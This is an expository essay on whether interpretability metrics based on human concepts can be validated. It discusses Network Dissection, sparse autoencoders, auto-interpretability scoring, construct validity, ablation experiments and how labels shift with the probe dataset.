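# Whether interpretability metrics based on human concepts can be validated, and who should design them

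## What interpretability metrics measure and what validating one requires

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. Developers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but not what it learns, and the result is a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers build explanation methods to turn parts of a model's computation into an account a person can follow. They compare these methods using interpretability metrics, which are numbers meant to express how good an account is or how understandable a model's parts are. Many of these metrics compare a part of the model with a concept people already have, such as "dog" or "legal language". Researchers disagree about whether a high score on such a metric is evidence that the account is true or useful, and about whether the people who invent a method should choose how to score it.

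A neural network that sorts photographs into categories can contain thousands of units. A unit is any part of the network that yields one number per input, called its activation. If nearly all the photographs that activate a unit most strongly show dogs, a researcher might label that unit "dog". Network Dissection, a method from 2017, scores this kind of label by measuring how much the unit's most active image regions overlap with regions that people have marked as dog.

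Someone who calls "dog" a good label for a unit could mean that people understand it, that it describes what the unit does, or that knowing it helps somebody. A label can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. If the unit really tracked the grass that dogs in photographs tend to stand on, people would still understand "dog", but the label would be wrong. Even an accurate label may not help an engineer who needs to know why the network confuses two breeds of cat.

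Accuracy covers both when the unit is active and what its activity does to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability methods up to mid-2026, includes both in its definition of a feature, the internal counterpart of a concept. A feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and changing the feature must influence the behaviour connected with that concept. A unit could be active on every dog and on nothing else, yet have no effect on the output because later layers don't use it.

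### Kinds of explanation

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that most influenced an output, for example as a heat map laid over a photograph. It does not show how the network used those parts.

Concept-based explanation methods look for recognisable properties in the network's internal activations. Some start from a list that people supply. For example, a researcher gathers images with and without stripes and finds the direction in activation space that separates them. Other methods search without a list, and what they find is named afterwards. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) treats both sorts as "virtual neurons", functions that take the activations at some layer and return one number for how strongly the concept is present. Because both sorts share this form, the same metric can often score quite different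 methods.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) respond to an awkward fact about single neurons, which is that many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Let $h$ be the vector of activations at one place in the model. In its simplest form the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z.$$

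The vector $z$ has more entries than $h$, usually by some whole-number multiple, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ gives the strength of that feature. Training minimises the average, over activations from a large body of data, of

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

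The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting the non-zero entries would be more direct, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure cannot use it to adjust the weights. Developers also usually fix each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making $z$ any sparser. No term in this loss refers to a human concept. A person or a language model assigns the name "dog" later, after reading the inputs on which a feature is most active, so a low loss is no evidence that the name is correct.

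A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together produce one behaviour. In one well-studied case, a small language model sees A B C A B and continues with C. One component writes information about each item into the position after it, and a later component uses that information to find what followed B the first time. Researchers test a circuit by disabling it, which should destroy the behaviour, and by disabling everything else, which should leave the behaviour intact. Few circuits do well on both tests while staying small. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

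A language model writes the text descriptions of activations. Some describe a unit, based on the inputs that activate it most. Others describe a single activation vector, which is what the model under study represents at one moment. A common automatic test of unit descriptions has a language model read the description and predict how active the unit will be on various texts. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the auto-interpretability score.

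### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can be understandable without being plausible. For example, a person can understand the label "grass" but not believe that it describes a unit in a dog classifier. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

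They derive some strict rules from these definitions. Human ratings cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Correct answers supplied by humans cannot test it either, because they record what the model should do, and an explanation must also be faithful when the model makes mistakes.

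The rule about correct answers undermines the "dog" label less than it first seems to. Human labels are the right evidence for the claim that the unit is active where there are dogs, because somebody has to say where the dogs are. But no amount of overlap with those labels can settle whether the network uses the unit to recognise dogs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject user performance as a test of faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, though every highlight is unfaithful. Because an explanation simplifies the model, some input will always expose a gap between the two, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input instead of requiring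 perfect faithfulness.

What remains is to intervene on the model. If a concept corresponds to a direction $v$, Li and colleagues remove it from the activations by computing

$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\,v,$$

run the rest of the model on $h'$, and measure how much the output changes. Should the network go on recognising dogs just as well without its "dog" direction, the label may still describe when the unit is active, but it has lost its best support as an account of how the network works.

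### Tests with people and tests without them

An older scheme, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), sorts tests into three levels by how close they come to actual use. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation in the field rested largely on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it".

Application-grounded tests have real users perform the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanation, and experimenters check whether they catch more errors. A fair comparison includes explanations that human experts have written for the same purpose. Human-grounded tests also involve people but simplify the task, so researchers can recruit lay participants. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say what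 change to the input would alter the output. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and use a formal quantity as a proxy for quality, such as how few variables a model uses.

Overlap scores and the SAE loss are functionally-grounded proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though they also accept them when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. On this view, a proxy has authority only if an earlier human study supports it.

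The scheme is much less useful for testing faithfulness. The punctuation-mark system would pass an application-grounded test, the most demanding kind, even though all its explanations were false. Forward simulation comes closer to testing faithfulness, since a participant who predicts the model's outputs must have learned something about the model. But two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations, so an explanation that fits the outputs may describe the wrong computation.

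### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Nobody can observe depression or extraversion directly, and the questionnaires used to measure them are noisy. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied it to the fairness of computer systems, and others have since extended it to AI benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives working definitions of its main forms, which were written for AI agents but are easy to apply to interpretability.

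A test has content validity if it samples the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to score. Network Dissection's overlap score uses only a unit's strongest activations. It leaves out weaker activations, which may follow some other concept, and everything that happens downstream of the unit. Researchers using a metric with such gaps have to either measure more of the construct or make narrower claims.

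To have criterion validity, a score must correlate with an outside standard, either one available now (concurrent) or a later outcome (predictive). For readability, meaning how well people can comprehend a concept, the standard is easy to find, because one can ask people. Li and colleagues report that human evaluation correlates highly with automatic measures of how similar in meaning a concept's most activating words are. Predictive validity would be a more demanding test of an interpretability metric, because the units with the best scores would have to be the ones whose labels later help people predict or repair the model's errors.

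Convergent validity requires different measures of the same property to agree. If two faithfulness metrics rank ten methods in opposite orders, at least one of them is not measuring faithfulness.

Discriminant validity requires that a score not track things it was not meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression test, which should not predict anxiety-related outcomes equally well, but cautions that no principled threshold determines how much unwanted correlation is too much. A score for a unit's label might track how common the concept is in the dataset, how large the labelled regions are, or how fluently the description reads. A random baseline tests discriminant validity by replacing what the network learned with random values. If the score stays high, it does not measure learning.

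Before a measure can be validated, it has to give consistent results. Li and colleagues computed each measure twice on the same concepts, taking a correlation of 0.9 as the usual minimum, and also checked consistency across subsets of the data. They dropped four measures as unreliable, including an auto-interpretability score. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this result is stronger evidence against the scoring pipeline of that time than against later versions. Still, it shows that a widely used metric can fail a check that psychologists treat as routine.

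### The missing answer key

An image classifier is easy to score because each test photograph is labeled with its correct category, and the score is the share the classifier gets right. Scoring an explanation this way would require already knowing what the model computes, which is what the explanation is supposed to tell us. This is the problem of ground truth, the correct explanation known independently of the method being tested.

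Suppose a heat map for a photograph of a bird highlights the branch. The map is right if the model relies on the branch and wrong if it relies on the bird. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people cannot reliably tell these cases apart. A map that highlights the bird is no more trustworthy, because a flawed model may rely on the branch while a faulty map highlights the bird.

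Each of the substitutes researchers have found has a known weakness. The most common is a dataset in which people have marked the relevant regions or words. Dembinsky and colleagues note that scores against such annotations tend to reflect plausibility. They add that a map highlighting the centre of every image can score well, and that a truthful explanation of a badly behaved model will score poorly. Researchers can avoid human opinion by deleting the supposedly important parts of an input and checking whether the output changes. But if the input contains the same information twice, the output may not change even though the explanation was right. Researchers can also build models whose mechanism they know in advance and check explanations against that mechanism, but these models are small.

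Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. They discuss a feature labelled a "borzoi detector", after the breed of dog, and observe that such names can reflect subjective choices. "Borzoi", "dog" and "long narrow muzzle" might all fit the recorded activations.

### How little the field agrees

Dembinsky and colleagues give the fullest count of proposed metrics. Their literature search ended in January 2025, and their review covers only automatic metrics, excluding studies with human participants. Of the 1,459 papers they found, 362 introduced a metric or a variant of one. The reviewers merged the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups by similarity of method. Half the groups come from five papers or fewer, and eight come from a single paper. The literature directly supports only six of the groups for concept-based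 explanations and two for natural-language explanations, although the reviewers think many more could be adapted.

Having many metrics need not be a bad sign, since explanations have several qualities worth measuring. The more serious finding is that few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, so a score of 0.6 often has no meaning outside the paper that reports it. New metrics also usually appear in the same paper as a new explanation method, and some methods optimise the same quantity that is later used to evaluate them. Dembinsky and colleagues worry that this is circular, since a good score on a metric the method has optimised may be poor evidence of anything else.

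More than a year after that search closed, Barez and colleagues still report that the study of model internals has no widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, and circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, even where both serve the same purpose. Comparisons with simple baselines are often missing. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for a common evaluation: faithfulness of attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They call this a starting point, and concede that their specific metrics are not the only correct ones and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask, more basically, that interpretability methods produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims.

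## The case for scoring interpretability by agreement with human concepts

A metric based on human concepts can meet at least two of those demands. Two laboratories that score the same network against the same labelled photographs will get the same number, and the label "dog" is a claim that further photographs can refute. Defenders of such metrics also make a more basic argument, that a model is always interpretable to someone. The numbers in a network are neither clear nor obscure until a person tries to read them, so a measure that leaves people out, such as how few features an SAE uses at once, measures some other property. That property may go along with interpretability, but this needs evidence.

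*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) defines interpretability as agreement with a set of concepts that people have already labelled. It does so because whether a network is "disentangled", with each unit tracking a single thing, depends on what people count as one thing. For example, a unit that responds to both horses and dogs is mixed if you count them as separate concepts, but not if you count both as four-legged animals.

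Researchers who study the images that most activate a unit can easily find a common thread and name it after the fact. Fixing the set of concepts in advance prevents this and lets researchers give every network the same test. The set also matters to who designs the metric, because its labels came from five image datasets built for other tasks, and most of the people who drew the outlines had no stake in how any unit would score. Bau and colleagues still picked the datasets, merged the labels and set the thresholds, and two of them had helped build one of the datasets.

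### Network Dissection step by step

The combined dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Software assigns the colour labels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped 29 words that were too general (such as "machine" for "car") and kept only labels with at least ten images. Coverage is very uneven, with an average of 59,250 images per colour label and 38 per scene label.

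They then run every image through the network. A unit in this kind of network produces a coarse grid of activations, one for each region of the image. For each unit $k$ they choose a threshold $T_k$ such that

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,$$

where $a_k$ is the unit's activation at any location in any image. The unit therefore counts as active only at its top 0.5% of locations. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that carry the label $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

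$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The bars denote pixel counts. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$, because some source datasets have no labels for certain categories.

Suppose Broden had only three photographs, and we want to know whether a unit detects dogs:

| Photograph | Active pixels | Dog pixels | Intersection | Union |
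|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 400 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Sheep in a field | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 3,500 | 300 | 4,000 |

The IoU is 300/4,000, or 0.075. The second photograph lowers it by adding dog pixels that the unit missed, and the third by adding active pixels with no dog.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit passes even though it covers less than 9% of the dog pixels and most of its active pixels lie on something else. The cut-off looks lax partly because a unit that is active on few pixels cannot score high for a much larger concept. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels and the concept fills 5%, its IoU can be at most 0.1, and would be about 0.005 if its activity were unrelated to the concept. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the cut-off changes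 the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

If a unit passes the cut-off for several concepts, it keeps only the label with the highest score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its detectors. Ten dog detectors count once, so a layer scores higher for covering a wider range of concepts.

Bau and colleagues describe IoU as "comparable across networks", and their comparisons give sensible results. Colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers, while object and part detectors appear mostly in later ones. Networks trained to recognise scenes have more detectors than those trained to recognise single objects, which is consistent with scenes containing many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since it never received colour as input.

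They also had people check the labels. Raters saw fifteen images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters accepted. For these units, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of the human descriptions in a second round. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, reports that raters accepted 75% of the object labels in the last layer but only 39% of the texture labels.

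This is evidence of criterion validity, with human judgement as the outside standard, and the evidence is much stronger for objects than for textures. It is also narrow, because the test excluded every unit that people had been unable to describe and measured only plausibility.

### The rotation test

A sceptic might suspect that almost any combination of units would match one of the 1,197 concepts. Earlier research gave this some support, finding that random mixtures of units were no harder to interpret than single units. Bau and colleagues tested the suspicion by mixing the units of a layer without changing what the network can do.

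Take a layer with two units, one that measures "dog" with activation $d$ and one that measures "grass" with activation $g$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

$$r_1 = \frac{d+g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{g-d}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Neither new unit is a good dog detector, but no information is lost, because the next layer can recover $d$ as $(r_1-r_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The experiment rotated all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations, $g$ is now the rest of the network, and $Q$ is a random rotation, then a network that applies $g(Q^{\top}r)$ to the rotated activations $r = Qf(x)$ gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

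The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn directly from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of a network with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

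The design controls for nearly everything that could inflate a concept score. The original and rotated layers contain the same information, support the same accuracy and have the same number of units, and both are scored with the same photographs, concepts and thresholding rule. They differ only in their axes, so neither the long list of concepts nor the network's accuracy can explain why the original layer scored higher. Training must have lined up some of the individual units with things that people have words for.

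Looking at images would have been a less reliable way to learn this. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the images that most activate a rotated unit look like a consistent set of heads, but the unit's IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best original head detector.

Bau and colleagues concede that their measure does not capture discriminative power, meaning how well a layer's activations separate the categories the network has to tell apart. The rotation test shows this, since most of the detectors vanished but the network performed just as well. Ordinary training can also change the number of detectors with little effect on accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations to speed up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Across a range of networks, those with more object detectors tended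 to do better on new classification tasks, but the network with the most detectors was not the best at recognising human actions.

Supporters think the metric is worth having because it is independent of accuracy, so no accuracy benchmark could replace it. Critics cite the same result to question whether the score is evidence about the computation, since it can fall sharply while the computation stays the same.

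### From a fixed list to written descriptions

With a fixed list of concepts, a unit can follow a clear concept and still score badly because that concept isn't in Broden. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), calls a comprehensive labelled set a strong assumption and describes several methods that relax it. One searches for logical combinations of labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which raises the IoU. Another uses a model trained on both images and text to match a unit's top images with any of 20,000 common English words, so nobody has to outline anything. The survey also covers an experiment on image-generating networks, in which removing the units labelled "tree" led to scenes with fewer trees. In that case, the human label predicted both when the units were active and what they did.

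For language models, researchers dropped the list. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains the procedure. GPT-4 is given the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that most activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, is given only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The auto-interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

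This keeps the central idea of Network Dissection. A description scores well only if a reader can tell from its words alone when the neuron will be active, so the neuron has to respond to something that ordinary language can express. But a language model now stands in for the human reader, which creates a new risk that a description might help the simulator in some way that people cannot understand. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

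The metric could also produce results that were unfavorable to its inventors. When OpenAI announced the work, it reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Bills and colleagues then searched for directions in that layer's activation space that would be easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718. The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks because the search used the score itself as its target.

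They had a second and more demanding score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n{=}\mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulator's prediction for neuron $n$, $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation, and $D$ measures the distance between two sets of output probabilities. A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron without affecting the output, and 0 means they do no better than $\mu$. The score took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

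Even this score does not test whether a description explains what the neuron is for. If the simulator predicts every activation correctly, the output cannot change and the score is 1, whatever the neuron does to later layers. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. The description "active on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later found high error rates and little causal effect even for the most confident of these descriptions.

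### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when an SAE has millions of features. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed tests that use less compute by treating a description as a classifier. A good description should pick out most of the text that activates a feature (high recall) and little of the text that does not (high precision).

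In detection, a language model reads the description and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, every passage has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right words but omits the context in which they activate the feature can therefore score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

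Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that scoring 100,000 features with an open model, Llama 70b, would cost about \$3,600 by simulation, \$676 by fuzzing and \$588 by detection. They also compared the scores of 81 descriptions with human ratings of how well each description fitted the text. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With so few descriptions, these gaps are probably too small to show which test is best, but the two cheap tests seem no worse than the expensive one. The cheap tests are also less sensitive to the choice of scoring model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same descriptions higher simulation scores than Llama did, whereas the two models' detection and fuzzing scores were similar. Simulation scores from two laboratories are therefore comparable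 only if both used the same scoring model.

The choice of test passages matters as much as the choice of test. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test uses 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random passages that do not, one of which contains "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it correctly classifies all the activating passages and 99 of the random ones, for an average accuracy of 99.5%. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and it gets 75% if half the activating passages contain "won't". The test barely penalises the broad description because so few random passages contain "stop". EleutherAI recognised that random passages are a weak check on precision and suggested using passages that activate similar features instead.

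The activating passages also need to be chosen carefully. Descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations tend to be concise and specific, but Paulo and colleagues found that they fit the weaker activations badly. A test that uses only the strongest activations would miss this. Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions on ten passages from each tenth of the activation range, which covers far more of a unit's behaviour than Network Dissection's top 0.5%.

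Some features can be understood only through their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it but makes the model produce words about reputation. To score descriptions of effects, they strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability a language model assigns to the description. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average. A poor score for agreement with the input may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the concept in the feature's input instead of its effects.

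### Whose concepts

If interpretable means interpretable to a particular person, a list of labels chosen by other people is a compromise. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but most patients don't know the word. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) follows this reasoning and defines concept alignment relative to a particular observer.

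They illustrate the definition with a game. A person has a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, such as the size or colour of an object in a picture. They also have a display of the machine's variables. They turn a knob, watch which variables move, and try to give each variable the name of a knob. The machine's concepts align with the person's if this transfer of names works. In the simplest case, where the person can change each concept without affecting the others, every machine variable must have the form

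$$M_j = \mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big).$$

$H_{\pi(j)}$ is the one human concept that $M_j$ follows, and $N_j$ is random noise. The equation has two conditions. First, changing any other concept while that one stays fixed must not change $M_j$. Otherwise the size and colour knobs might both move the same variable, and the person could not name it. Second, as the concept increases, $M_j$ must on average always rise or always fall. Otherwise a variable might depend on size alone but jump around so much as size increased that nobody could tell what its values meant. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which researchers could already measure, but most of the existing measures reveal little about the second condition.

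This fills a gap in metrics that reward a match with labels. Bau and colleagues show a unit that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. Network Dissection gives such a unit its best-scoring label and does not account for the rest of its behaviour. The unit would fail the first condition for any observer who thinks of white ellipsoids and jets as separate things.

The same condition rules out concept leakage, in which a variable contains information that its name does not suggest. Suppose developers train a network to report a figure's shape and size, using correct labels for both, and then build a classifier that reads only those two variables. The classifier should not be able to predict the figure's position in the picture, but in experiments of this kind, classifiers have done so better than chance. A metric that checks only whether the shape and size variables match their labels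 would miss this. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage as the advantage that the best predictor of position gains from reading the variables, once the experimenter has removed any correlation between position and the named concepts. They prove that this advantage is zero for aligned variables.

Marconato and colleagues' framework is harder to use than a fixed list. It needs labels from the actual observer, and crowd workers cannot supply a radiologist's concepts. It also requires changing one concept while holding the others constant, which is easy with computer-drawn shapes but much harder with photographs. The definition extends to concepts that influence one another, such as the temperature and colour of hot metal, but they know of no existing metric suited to that case.

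People's concepts differ, which creates a tension in the case for scoring networks by human concepts. A fixed list of concepts makes scores comparable because it leaves out these differences. Using each person's own vocabulary would account for them, but the same network could then get a different score for each observer. One compromise would be to fix a separate list for each audience, such as radiologists, and to report every score as relative to that list. Networks could then be compared within an audience, which is probably all that the argument that "interpretable" means "interpretable to someone" can support.

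Marconato and colleagues do not claim that perfect alignment guarantees understanding, since a person who is inattentive or overloaded can misread a well-aligned explanation. Perfect alignment is also unnecessary, because people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently. Marconato and colleagues also distinguish alignment from faithfulness, since an explanation can have either one without the other.

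## The case that agreement with human concepts does not show how a model works

If an explanation can be aligned with human concepts without being faithful to the model, a good score for agreement with those concepts is not yet evidence about how the model works. Critics add that a unit can match a concept that the model doesn't use, and that a model can rely on patterns people have no word for. They conclude that a metric that rewards familiar concepts would give a high score to a "dog" unit that later layers don't use, and a low score to a nameless unit that determines the output. This reasoning is hard to fault, so the dispute is mostly about how often these things happen.

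### Presence and use

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must remove the concept's contribution to the prediction. Network Dissection tests only for activity, and Freiesleben finds even those results weak. The best example units in the 2017 paper have an IoU of about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the best score, only a small fraction of units pass even the 0.04 cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Yet up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

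The small overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because IoU has a ceiling for large objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an airplane unit with an IoU of only 0.09. In a different dataset, the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of the accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, where guessing gives 50%). The unit clearly responds to airplanes, but it is not a precise detector. Only two of that dataset's 1,000 categories are airplanes. If the categories are equally large and the unit has the same error rate on airplanes and other objects, only about one in 85 of the photographs it picks out would show an airplane.

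Defenders have answered the objection about use by switching units off. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this one unit at a time in an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing because the typical loss was much smaller, and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm.

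Groups of units can do far more damage than single ones. Bau, Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". They then removed units and tested whether the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%:

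| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The test used new images rather than the training images used for the ranking, so lucky selection does not explain the result.

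But this experiment selected important units first and then looked at their labels. It shows that important units can have sensible labels, but users of Network Dissection need to know whether a good label indicates that a unit is important. Zhou and colleagues found only a modest link. Removing units with a higher IoU tended to do more damage to accuracy on the class they affected most, but a unit's selectivity for one class predicted this damage better. Removing units with a higher IoU also tended to do less damage to overall accuracy.

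Bau and colleagues did start from the labels when they switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" in a network that generates pictures of churches. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. This experiment meets both of Freiesleben's conditions fairly well, and Freiesleben calls an earlier version of the work a strong step in the right direction. But nearly half the tree area remained, so other parts of the network must also draw trees.

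### Labels that change with the photographs

These experiments test what a unit does but assume its label is correct. In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested the labels in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by changing the probe dataset, the set of labelled photographs that a method uses to find concepts. They applied Network Dissection to the same 123 units of a scene classifier with two of the datasets that make up Broden, first ADE20k (19,733 images) and then Pascal (10,103). Sixty units got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Such a unit might respond to both concepts, but its IoU for the other dataset's label was usually below the 0.04 cut-off.

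The network was the same both times, so the labels partly reflect what the photographs contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Methods that look for a concept's direction in activation space had the same problem. For 32 concepts, the directions learned from each dataset recognised the concept well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). An experimenter who removes "the dog direction" may therefore remove something quite different depending on which photographs defined it. This problem affects comparisons between networks less than claims about single units, because every network is scored on the same photographs.

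Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether the concepts are simple enough to explain a network's predictions. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their toilets if toilets are harder for it to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect each Broden concept from a standard network's features and scored them by normalised average precision. This measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, corrected for how rare the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. In a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One existing method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

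Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation must use concepts that are easy to learn. This seems too strict, because several unreliable cues together can identify a scene better than any one of them, so even a poor toilet detector could help a network recognize a bathroom. Their result is better read as a warning that an explanation may name things that merely accompany the cue the network uses.

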